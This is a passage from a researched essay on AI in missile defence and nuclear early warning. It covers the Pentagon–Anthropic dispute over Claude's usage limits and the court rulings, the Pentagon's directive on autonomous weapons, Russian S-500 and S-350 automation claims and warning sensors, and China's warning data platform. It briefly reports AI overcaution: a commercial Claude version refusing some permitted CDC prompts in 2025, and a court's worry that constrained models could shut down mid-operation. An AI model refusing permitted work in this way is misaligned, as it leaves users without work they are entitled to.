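The question of who may authorise a shot also came up in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the large language model Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

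In December, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to suppose that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them. He asked whether Anthropic would refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the exchange. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the Pentagon's version "patently false" and said that every draft the company proposed would have let its models support missile defence.

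Other accounts differ in the details. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a defence official who described a single ICBM and a meeting in January. The official paraphrased Amodei as saying that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Michael later dated the exchange to 4 December in a sworn declaration to the court. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines.

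On a podcast in March, Michael described the missile as Chinese and said the United States might have only 90 seconds to respond. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him as saying that Anthropic answered, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that". The company offered another exception for drone swarms. This account is closer to Anthropic's version than the first reports were, though Michael's accounts are compatible with each other if each use of an exception would have required a call. The draft contracts would be better evidence than memories of a meeting. The court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions.

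Michael's scenario mixes two kinds of attack. A glider flying at 3 km a second and 90 seconds from its target is about 270 km away and inside the atmosphere. But Michael called an autonomous shot low-risk "because it's in space", which fits an orbital interceptor firing at a rocket on its way up. Neither case would leave time to phone a company, so the contract would have to grant any permission in advance.

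### The ultimatum and the two court rulings

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

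The courts have split over the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the one made under a law covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage. She also noted that on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

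The other law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under it by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion, explains that the law covers "any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion and deception, and did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

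The exclusion therefore remains in force, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Even if Anthropic wins, it may be too late for Claude to keep its old role. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

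### What each side gets right

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them, not suppliers, answer for military decisions. An army cannot list every emergency in advance, and Michael said he could not predict 20 years of uses for AI. If a contract prohibits a broad category of uses and then makes exceptions, an officer facing a new situation may hesitate over whether an exception applies. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

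The technical worry is that Claude might refuse a request or stop working during an operation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic showed in the California case that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A ban on autonomous weapons would have been only a contractual limit, with no mechanism to block a shot. But a company can train a model to refuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, so it should catch many such refusals. But tests cannot cover every emergency,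 and the appeals court pointed out that the Pentagon cannot use the same version for ever.

Anthropic's case starts from a manufacturer's knowledge of its product's faults. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That could be true whoever has the right to decide, and a contract allowing every lawful use would not make the models reliable enough for all of them. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and terms, but objects to the use of a law against hostile saboteurs in a contract dispute. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

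The Pentagon had good reason to reject any arrangement that required a call during an attack, but it could have done so by buying from another company. The wider designation is harder to justify on technical grounds, because all such models are unpredictable. At the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Yet the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors' models. Google, OpenAI and xAI have accepted the Pentagon's terms, so limits on how the Pentagon uses their models will have to come mainly from law and its own rules.

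### Would a language model suit the task?

Amodei told Hegseth in February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence. But a language model is a poor choice for the calculations in Michael's 90 seconds. It produces text in small pieces called tokens. A model that generates 100 tokens a second and needs 500 to reason and answer would use five of the 90 seconds on a single answer. Conventional fire-control software already does these calculations, and engineers can test it against the laws of motion. A language model might give a different answer if someone rearranged the same data, and running it in a distant data centre would add another point of failure.

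Michael argued that a human operator may not be able to tell targets apart by eye. That is a good reason to automate, but Patriot's automatic mode has fired without a language model for decades. A smaller neural network trained on sensor data would tell warheads from decoys faster than a language model and would be easier to test.

Language models could do more before an attack than during one. They could write and check fire-control code, invent unusual attacks for crews to practise against, or look for contradictions between intelligence reports. During an attack, a commander could use a model to check which sensors disagree, as long as no shot depended on its output. These uses would still affect who or what the system fires at, but in most cases people would have time to find mistakes.

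### When a mistaken interception is grave

The usual justification for allowing a model in missile defence, even when it is considered too unreliable for autonomous weapons, is that a mistaken launch does less harm. An interceptor fired at a false track typically burns up or falls into the sea, and the defender loses one expensive missile. If the interceptor isn't fired at a real nuclear warhead, a city may be lost.

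Suppose an interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, and a mistaken shot would do a thousandth as much harm as a warhead that gets through. If there is no need to save interceptors for later, firing is worthwhile once the chance that the object is a warhead reaches 0.2 per cent. If a mistaken shot would do a tenth as much harm, the chance has to be about 17 per cent. The right level of automation therefore depends heavily on what the object might be if it is not a warhead.

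Nothing comparable justifies a mistaken nuclear launch. Nobody can recall an ICBM once it is launched, its warheads could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and the country it hits would probably retaliate. Launching early would save only the missiles in their silos, not the city under attack.

Some mistaken interceptions could still be very serious. Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003. An orbital interceptor might hit a rocket carrying astronauts or another government's satellite, because it has to fire while the rocket's engines are burning, when the rocket's destination may be unclear. If software that could fire by itself observed 300 space launches a year and mistook one in 1,000 for an attack, it would shoot at a harmless rocket about once every three years. Advance notice of launches would reduce the risk, but in 1995 Norway's notice failed to reach the Russian radar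 crews.

The interceptor might also hit a Russian or Chinese missile on a test flight, or one aimed at a third country. Michael called such a shot low-risk, arguing that "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". This assumes that the software has identified the target correctly, which is the point most in doubt. The missile's owner could regard the shot as an act of war, especially if it happened over its own territory.

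Launching an interceptor could cause alarm even if it misses. Interceptors launched from Alaska against a North Korean missile would fly roughly towards Russia, whose radar crews would have to distinguish them from ICBMs. If software launches interceptors in response to a false track, US leaders may take the launch as evidence that the attack is real, although it was based on the same error.

### The rules on human control

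The Pentagon's main rule for the interception decision is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012. The January 2023 version requires these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Senior officials must generally approve such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

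The directive exempts some defensive systems from that review, including weapons that protect a staffed base or vehicle against sudden or very heavy attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode fits this description when it defends a base. An orbital interceptor that defends a whole country is much harder to call local defence, so it would probably need the full review. The directive also requires realistic testing and retesting after changes, which matters for software that engineers keep retraining.

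Directive 3000.09 is a policy that a defence secretary can rewrite. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes but has not written the directive's main provisions into law. A weapon can therefore be used lawfully without a person approving each shot. Hegseth's January 2026 order has made this more important because it removes further limits that a supplier might have set by contract.

Commitments on nuclear weapons are stricter about the final decision. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted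 a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. The Trump administration told the Washington Post in February 2026 that a human would remain in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons".

Early warning is mostly outside these commitments:

| Rule or commitment | What it covers | Does it cover early warning? |
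|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Weapons with autonomous functions, including interceptors | No, unless the warning software is part of a weapon |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | Yes, in effect, but without mentioning AI |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | Nuclear safeguards and human action in carrying out the president's decision | Not by name |
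| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Yes, if warning counts as part of the command system |
| Trump administration statement, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |

The 2022 paper promises human control over actions "critical to informing" nuclear decisions, which plainly include issuing a missile warning. Shanahan notes that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. He welcomes the Biden–Xi statement but thinks it does not address the harder problem, which is that AI can shape what a leader believes before the leader makes a decision. A president could comply with the Biden–Xi statement by personally deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, yet rely on a warning that no person had checked.

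Shanahan proposes that American leaders require staff to disclose any generative AI they use in assessments that support nuclear options. Warning crews could adopt a similar rule for machine learning, so that every alert showed which findings came from a trained model and which came directly from a sensor. Labelling the findings would take almost no time during an attack if engineers built it into the software.

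## Russia's S-500 and the warning network behind it

The Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov says that Russia's newest air and missile defence system, the S-500 Prometheus, can pick targets and fire at them automatically using "elements of artificial intelligence". If he is right, Russia already has in service something like the automation that General Guetlein wants for Golden Dome. But the evidence that the S-500 uses AI is poor, and there are also doubts about the satellites and radars that would have to warn Russia of an attack.

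### A mobile system for aircraft and ballistic missiles

The Russian company Almaz-Antey developed the S-500 to fill the gap between ordinary air defence and strategic missile defence, according to a factbox from TASS, a Russian state news agency. The system's launchers, radars and command post travel on trucks. Russia has not officially published its exact performance, so the figures that follow come from reports and claims.

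Each battery has four radar vehicles, according to CSIS. Two search for targets, one guides interceptors towards several kinds of target, and one, the 77T6, specialises in ballistic missiles. Together they can reportedly detect a ballistic missile 2,000 km away and an aircraft 800 km away. Forbes' *Russia Has Just One S-500 Air-Defense System* (2024) lists three radars, two of them identical to those of the older S-400. The S-500's value as a missile defence depends largely on the 77T6, but the article cites the radar specialist Thomas Withington, who wrote in 2022 that this radar's capabilities "remain unknown".

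One type of interceptor has a range of 400 km and is for aircraft and cruise missiles. Another family, the 77N6, reportedly reaches 500 to 600 km and is for ballistic missiles and low-orbiting satellites. According to Sputnik's *God of Fire* (2024), an article from Russian state media, the system can engage ten ballistic targets at once, travelling at up to 7 km a second. At that speed a warhead covers 600 km in about 86 seconds. Two American Trident submarine missiles can together carry more than ten warheads, not counting decoys.

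Alexei Krivoruchko, then a deputy defence minister, wrote in 2020 that the S-500 could stop missiles with ranges of up to 3,500 km, as well as ICBMs in the terminal phase and, "in certain cases", in midcourse. However, official Russian sources put its maximum interception height at 100 to 200 km, according to Vranic's *Russia begins series production of S-500 air-defence system*. An ICBM warhead climbs to more than 1,000 km and falls from 200 km to 100 km in about half a minute, so the S-500 could reach it only at the very end of midcourse.

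Russia plans its air and missile defences around defeating an American-led air and missile campaign, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. This helps explain why the S-500 has to deal with both aircraft and ballistic missiles. TASS expects it to work with S-300 and S-400 batteries and with the defences of Moscow and the surrounding industrial region.

Moscow has a separate missile defence, the A-135, which entered service in 1995. It has a large radar called Don-2N and 68 short-range interceptors at five sites, according to *Early warning*, a page on Pavel Podvig's website about Russian nuclear forces. Russia has removed the system's 32 long-range interceptors and is upgrading the software of its radar and command centre. Western analysts generally believe that the remaining interceptors carry nuclear warheads. If they do, firing one means setting off a nuclear explosion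 over Russia, so a decision to intercept is also a decision to use nuclear weapons. Sputnik describes the S-500's interceptors as destroying their targets by collision. If so, Moscow could fire at a warhead without using a nuclear weapon, and letting software fire the S-500's interceptors would be a much smaller step than automating the A-135.

### From a 2009 design to a regiment on duty

Almaz-Antey announced in September 2009 that it was preparing a preliminary design for the S-500 and expected to finish development in four to five years. The date for series production slipped from 2014 to 2017, then to 2021 and 2025. CSIS suggests that Russia may have delayed the system on purpose, to keep production lines free for the S-400 and its export customers.

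The claimed range has some support from outside Russia. In May 2018 an S-500 interceptor hit a target about 480 km away in a test, according to an unnamed American intelligence source. In July 2021 the Russian defence ministry released footage of a launch against what it called a high-speed ballistic target. It said the test had confirmed the system's specifications but did not say what they were.

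Sources give different dates for the S-500's entry into service because officials have announced it in stages. A deputy prime minister, Yury Borisov, said in September 2021 that deliveries had begun. Janes (2021), the defence publisher, reported the following month that a unit near Moscow had the first set, but said it might be mainly for training or limited service. In December 2024 the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, said the first regiment was nearly complete. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced on 17 December 2025 that this regiment had entered combat duty.

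The S-500 then appeared in the broadcast of Moscow's Victory Day parade in May 2026. The Russian news site www1.ru (2026) reported that Knutov took this as a sign that the system exists and is on duty. Footage of the vehicles is good evidence that they exist, but it doesn't show that they can hit a warhead.

Very little is known about the S-500 in combat. According to the Kyiv Post, Ukrainian intelligence reported launchers near the Kerch Bridge, in occupied Crimea, in the summer of 2024. Launchers there would be within reach of Ukrainian missiles, but the report does not establish that the system shot any down or that Ukraine destroyed any part of it. When Belousov made his announcement, Militarnyi's *Russia Announces Combat Deployment of First S-500 SAM Regiment* noted it was unclear whether the regiment had any combat experience.

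### What "elements of artificial intelligence" could mean

Knutov made the AI claim in 2022, and Sputnik quoted it two years later without naming the original publication. He wrote that in automatic mode the S-500 can identify the type of target, separate friend from foe, choose the most dangerous target, select a missile and fire. Operators supervise, an arrangement known as a human on the loop, and can instead carry out every step by hand.

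A computer can perform every one of these steps with rules that engineers wrote in advance:

- It can classify targets and check the coded replies of friendly aircraft, as Patriot does.
- It can rank targets by time to arrival. A missile 300 km away at 3 km a second arrives in 100 seconds, while an aircraft 100 km away at 250 m a second takes 400, so the missile comes first although it is further off.
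- It can look up which interceptor suits the target's height and speed, and fire once the predicted meeting point is within range.

Machine learning might improve the classification, but Knutov did not mention training data, a learned model or retraining.

Other sources offer little confirmation that the S-500 uses AI. The official statements that TASS quotes are about targets, tests and delivery dates, not AI, and CSIS does not list AI among the system's features. Another Russian commentator, Alexei Zakharov, has praised the S-500's computers for distributing targets well among the launchers, according to www1.ru's *S-500 "Prometheus" anti-aircraft defense system can even take down stealth fighters* (2025). Conventional algorithms can do this task, known as weapon-target assignment, and Zakharov was arguing from "fragments of available information".

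Knutov seems to be working partly from guesswork. In www1.ru's *Unique Architecture of S-500 Prometheus SAM System Revealed* (2025), he described a single command post with one part for missile defence and another for air defence. He said "I assume" when describing the type of radar in the air-defence part, which someone with access to the design would not need to do.

People closer to the Russian defence industry have been more cautious about AI in general. Khomyakov, Logvinov and colleagues (2025), engineers at a design bureau in Tula, present AI in a unified radar network as a concept in *Когнитивные региональные системы контроля воздушного пространства* ("Cognitive regional airspace control systems"). Nemchenko (2023) is more critical in *Искусственный интеллект или машинное обучение* ("Artificial intelligence or machine learning"), a set of slides for a research centre that the missile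 manufacturer Almaz-Antey shares with MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university. The slides call AI the media equivalent of President Reagan's Star Wars programme, which they describe as a bluff, and repeat a joke that the Russian abbreviation for AI stands for "skilful imitation". Neither work is about the S-500, so the system could still contain a trained model.

### Where the three-to-four-second response time came from

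Several websites give the S-500 a response time of three to four seconds, compared with nine to ten for the S-400. Army Recognition's *Russia to deploy two variants of S-500 Prometheus air defense missile system* lists this as a specification. The figure probably began as a remark about something else, so it may not show that the system's software is very fast.

On 27 June 2012 the head of the Russian air force, Viktor Bondarev, told a press conference that he expected the first S-500s in 2013, as reported in RIA Novosti's *Russia May Deploy First S-500 Missiles in 2013* (2012). A fuller copy of the report, on DefenceTalk, shows that he then spoke about the training of air defence crews. "We have improved the response time to airborne threats to 3-4 seconds," he said, compared with nine to ten before. No unit had an S-500 at the time, so he was describing an improvement that crews had made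 without it.

Later writers seem to have combined the two remarks. An article on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, attributes the crews' old figure to the S-400 and says Bondarev claimed that the S-500 "will also have" this response time. The blog Russian Defense Policy calls Bondarev "an inveterate optimist" for his S-500 delivery dates.

It is also unclear what the number measures. It could be the time from detection to a decision, or from a decision to launch. www1.ru's *Lightning-fast Destruction* (2024) reports that a serving Russian officer said an S-400 needed 30 to 90 seconds to destroy an American-made ATACMS missile. That presumably includes the interceptor's flight, so it is consistent with a response time of ten seconds or four. Saving six seconds would help a missile defence, but the saving could come from faster processors, better radios or more crew practice.

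### The S-350 in Ukraine

Russia has made a stronger claim about a smaller system, the S-350 Vityaz, which entered service in late 2019 and has a range of up to 120 km. In May 2023 an unnamed source told Sputnik that an S-350 had detected, tracked and destroyed several Ukrainian aircraft and drones in fully automatic mode. The industry minister, Denis Manturov, repeated this on the record in June and called it a world first, according to Sputnik's *Which Russian Weapons Systems Have Built-In AI?* (2023).

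By Paul Scharre's account, a Patriot battery in automatic mode shot down an American F/A-18 twenty years before the S-350 engagement, so the Russian system's shot was not a world first. In DefenseMirror's *Russia’s S-350 Missile System using AI to Target Ukrainian Aircraft* (2023), the unnamed source explains that "automatic" meant "an operator just did not interfere in the running of the system". This was again a human on the loop, who could have cancelled the shot and chose not to.

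Sputnik's explanation is more modest than its headlines. It places Russian air defence computers under the heading "Old School AI" and writes of "basic automation". It says the S-350's computer chooses a missile, ranks the targets and works out which launcher should fire, and that the operators can approve the plan or enter another. Sputnik similarly says that Moscow's Don-2N radar detects targets automatically and offers its operators a course of action.

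The S-350 claim is plausible, since air defence computers have been able to do this for decades. But Russia has released no dates, places or recordings to check it against. It also has not said how often the computer misidentified a target, which would be the most useful figure given Patriot's record in Iraq. The War Zone's *Ukraine Appears To Have Destroyed Its First Russian S-350 Air Defense System* describes a video that emerged in early 2025 and appears to show Ukrainian forces destroying an S-350.

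The public evidence on both systems fits fixed-rule automation supervised by a person, and none of it shows machine learning. Classified systems may contain more than their makers advertise, but the claims about AI in these two come mostly from commentators and unnamed sources, and even they describe functions that do not need a trained model.

Exaggerated claims can still matter if other governments plan around them. Giles (2015) pointed out in *Russian Ballistic Missile Defense* that Russia complains about American defences, while hardly anyone discusses the strategic effect of Russia's own. Giles argued that if Russia's claims are accurate, its defences threaten deterrence at least as much as the American ones do.

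### How many warning satellites does Russia have?

An S-500 crew that already knows where a missile is coming from can point its radars in the right direction and prepare to fire. Russia gets this information from early warning satellites and large fixed radars, the same systems that would warn its leaders of a nuclear attack.

The current satellites, called Tundra, are part of a system known as EKS or Kupol. Russia launched the first in November 2015, after months with no working warning satellites, and had launched six by 2026. They follow long elliptical orbits and send their data to two command centres, including Serpukhov-15, where Stanislav Petrov was on duty in 1983. Four satellites are probably enough to keep every likely launch area in view, but reliable detection would probably take all ten planned satellites.

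Podvig's estimates of how many satellites still work have risen and fallen, according to the *Blog archive* of his website. He counted four in January 2024 and three in March 2025. On 28 December 2025 he wrote that the constellation was "not in good shape" and that perhaps only one satellite still worked, but he partly retracted this four days later.

He based his December estimate on public orbital data. Satellites drift, so their operators periodically fire the engines to correct the orbit, and each correction appears in the data as a small jump in the number of orbits per day. Cosmos-2541 had made no correction since March 2025, and Cosmos-2563 had made none since July. Cosmos-2552 seemed to have missed one due in November. For the previous generation of satellites, a missed correction had been a very good sign of failure, because they had to keep precise positions to detect missiles against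 the background of space.

Tundra satellites apparently look straight down at the Earth and can tolerate more drift. Other observers made this case to Podvig after his December post. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who catalogues satellites, noted that the high points of four orbits had stayed over much the same longitudes, while those of the two oldest satellites had clearly drifted away. Scott Tilley, who tracks satellites by their radio signals, found that all four had begun shifting west at about the same time, around September 2025. Four satellites are unlikely to fail together, so the shift looked planned. Tilley also picked up radio activity consistent with normal operation.

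Podvig called these arguments fairly convincing and accepted he might have "jumped the gun". He still thought a healthy constellation would make more distinct corrections, and expected the situation to become clearer within months. His website now says four satellites may have been operational in January 2026, including Cosmos-2546, which he had earlier considered dead. The best public estimate therefore rose from one to possibly four within one week. Even a satellite that holds its orbit and transmits may have a faulty infrared sensor, which orbital data would not reveal.

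### The radars, and the Ukrainian attacks on them

Russia's radar network is in better condition. Most of its stations now have radars of the Voronezh family, which replaced Soviet models and have a range of 6,000 km, according to CSIS's *Russia Adds 3 New Radars to Missile Early Warning System*. Podvig published an updated survey in August 2026. Combined with the list on his website, it gives this picture:

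| Station | Radars | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Olenegorsk, Kola Peninsula | 1 Soviet-era, 1 Voronezh | Unclear whether the old radar still works; the new one looked largely complete in 2021 |
| Pechora, northern Russia | 1 Soviet-era | Operational |
| Vorkuta, Arctic | 2 Voronezh | Operational |
| Lekhtusi, near St Petersburg | 1 Voronezh | Operational |
| Kaliningrad | 1 Voronezh | Operational |
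| Baranovichi, Belarus | 1 Soviet-era | Operational |
| Armavir, southern Russia | 2 Voronezh | Hit in 2024; unclear whether they work again |
| Orsk, near Kazakhstan | 1 Voronezh | Reported attack in 2024; damage unclear |
| Barnaul and Yeniseysk, Siberia | 1 Voronezh each | Operational |
| Mishelevka, near Irkutsk | 1 Soviet-era, 2 Voronezh | Operational |

Moscow's Don-2N and a newer space surveillance radar near Chekhov also contribute to early warning.

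Ukrainian drones attacked Armavir on 23 May 2024 and appear to have damaged both radars there. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, confirmed the damage on Telegram, while the defence ministry initially made no comment, according to www1.ru (2024). Podvig lists the Armavir radars as operational on his website, but he writes in his August survey that outsiders do not know whether they have resumed work. The station is important because Russia built it to close a gap in its southern radar coverage after it stopped using two Soviet-era radars in Ukraine.

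Three days later, there were reports of an attack on the radar at Orsk. *Giant Hole In Radar Coverage In Russia*, published by the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97, puts the range of that Ukrainian strike at 1,800 km and says Ukraine had disabled three strategic radars within a couple of months. Podvig, however, finds clear signs of damage only at Armavir. The article explains that the radars can detect a warhead thousands of kilometres away but did not stop the drones because they were designed to watch for objects much higher up.

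These radars matter far more for nuclear war than for shooting down Ukrainian drones. Under Russia's published nuclear doctrine, an attack on a critical site could justify nuclear use if losing the site would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia did not treat the May 2024 strikes as meeting this condition.

### What a radar cannot see, and how long it has to wait

The curve of the Earth limits a warning radar more than its power does. The greatest distance at which a radar can detect an object depends on the object's height, and basic geometry gives these limits for a radar at sea level:

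| Object | Height | Greatest distance along the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Low-flying drone | 100 m | 36 km |
| Hypersonic glider | 30 km | 620 km |
| Missile on a flattened path | 100 km | 1,120 km |
| ICBM warhead near the top of its path | 1,250 km | 3,700 km |

Real radars have much shorter ranges against low objects because their beams usually start a few degrees above the horizon. A beam that starts two degrees up would reach the drone only within about 3 km and the glider within about 435 km. It would still reach the warhead near the top of its path at about 3,500 km.

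An American ICBM fired from North Dakota would take about half an hour to reach Moscow, about 7,800 km away. A radar on the Kola Peninsula stands close to the missile's route, about 1,400 km before Moscow. On a standard ballistic path, the warhead would rise high enough for this radar to detect it about 12 minutes after launch, when it was still roughly 3,800 km away. The radar has a nominal range of 6,000 km, but it could not detect the warhead sooner because the Earth would be in the way.

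A working satellite would detect the same launch within about a minute. Without satellites, Russia would therefore have about 17 minutes of warning instead of 28. If a submarine launched a missile 2,000 km from a radar, Russia would lose only two or three minutes of warning, but the whole flight might last less than 15 minutes.

Experts disagree about how much the loss of warning satellites matters to Russia. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Missile Detection Capability Limited by Satellite Launch Delays*, written during the 2015 gap in satellite coverage, described Moscow as "nearly blind" to a first strike, which ignores Russia's radars. Podvig (1994) considered satellites vital to a launch-on-warning capability in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*. But he has argued for years that Russia depends on them much less than the United States does, and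 that their loss need not cause alarm. These positions are compatible if Russian leaders do not plan to launch on a satellite's warning alone, and Podvig believes Soviet leaders did not.

Without these satellites, Russia also lacks a second kind of evidence. A radar crew that picked up a strange object, as one did in 1995, could not check whether an infrared satellite had detected a launch from an American missile field.

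### Why software cannot replace a missing sensor

Better software could help Russia's remaining sensors detect fainter echoes near the horizon, calculate tracks from fewer readings, or incorporate data from S-400 and S-500 radars. Those improvements would save seconds. The six seconds that Bondarev credited to better training are about one per cent of the 11 minutes a satellite would provide.

Software cannot recover the 11 minutes, even with a larger model or a faster computer, because no information about the missile has yet reached a sensor. As with warheads and decoys, the new odds of an attack are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the readings are if there is an attack than if there is none. While the missile is below the horizon, the radar screen is equally likely to be empty whether or not an attack has begun, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds do not change.

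The same rule shows how a satellite can calm a crisis. Suppose a satellite detects a real attack 99 per cent of the time and reports a false one 0.1 per cent of the time. If it detects nothing, the ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.999, or about one in a hundred. Leaders who had put the odds of an attack at 1 to 1,000 could lower them to about 1 to 100,000. If the satellite is not working, the absence of a detection should not change the odds. Fusion software therefore has to distinguish a sensor that was observing and detected nothing from one that was not observing. A program that recorded both as "no launch detected" would reassure its users without evidence. One that filled the gap with a prediction based on troop movements or intelligence reports would present its old odds as a new reading.

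A different sensor can supply some of the missing evidence, but usually later. Sputnik says Perimeter, the Soviet-built system often called the Dead Hand, monitors ground tremors, radiation and air pressure as well as early warning data, and can order retaliation by itself if the General Staff does not respond. Other accounts, based on interviews with Soviet designers, say officers in a bunker make the final decision. Sputnik also says Russia switched Perimeter off in the 1990s and back on in 2011, but Podvig has written that it "never went away". Tremors and radiation are much harder to mistake for an attack than sunlight on cloud, but they come only after the first warheads have exploded.

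## China's early warning platform and its move towards launch on warning

China is building the kind of early warning network that Russia has struggled to keep working. Russia announced in October 2019 that it intended to help, according to Saunders (2021) in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. China's network now has infrared satellites, large radars and a prototype platform for combining their data. These could let China launch nuclear missiles before an incoming attack lands. For decades, it lacked the equipment to do this and apparently didn't want to.

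### What the Nanjing platform does

In September 2025 a team led by Li Xudong, an engineer at the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology, described a "distributed early warning detection big data platform" in the Chinese journal *Modern Radar*. The South China Morning Post quoted the paper at length in an article that The Star reprinted as *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage*. The team said the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had tested and deployed a prototype.

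The platform takes in data from radars, satellites, optical sensors and electronic reconnaissance systems in space, in the air, at sea and on land. Different suppliers built these systems at different times, and their data formats do not match. The platform leaves the systems in place and collects what each has already produced, such as tracks, images, launch alerts and target identifications. It then makes the combined data available to PLA headquarters.

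The platform handles warning data and has no interceptors. The newspaper reported that it can tell true warheads from decoys, but Li's team listed identifications among the data the platform collects, so other systems may be making them. The quoted results are about gathering and sharing data, and don't include a false-alarm rate or how often identifications were right. The team plans to use the data to train AI, which suggests that much of the machine learning is still to come.

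The claim that the platform can monitor 1,000 missiles at once seems to come from a figure for data-processing tasks. Li's team wrote that the prototype can schedule up to 1,000 of these tasks in parallel. A task might be converting a radar track into a common format or comparing it with a satellite alert. If three sensors observed each missile and the platform ran four tasks on each sensor's data, 1,000 tasks would cover only 83 missiles. If one task could process a whole batch of tracks, the platform might cover far more than 1,000 missiles. Either way, the sensors would first have to detect the missiles and tell them apart. The largest live test on record involved far fewer missiles. Asia Times describes PLA forces launching 16 ballistic missiles at once in the Gobi Desert, where a new radar reportedly detected and tracked them all.

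The platform moves data between sites using QUIC, a protocol that Google developed for the web. QUIC needs one exchange of messages before it can carry data, or none if the two computers have connected recently, while older encrypted connections typically need two. An exchange through a geosynchronous satellite takes about half a second, so QUIC would save between half a second and a second. QUIC also keeps streams of data separate, so a lost packet from one radar does not delay data from the others, which is useful on a congested or jammed network. But QUIC is public technology that most web browsers already have.

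The platform is more like C2BMC, the American network that passes tracking data between sensors and commanders, than the "Golden Dome–style shield" that Asia Times called it. Golden Dome had no settled design in 2025, as the South China Morning Post said, but a prototype for sharing data does not put China ahead in shooting down missiles.

### The satellites and radars behind it

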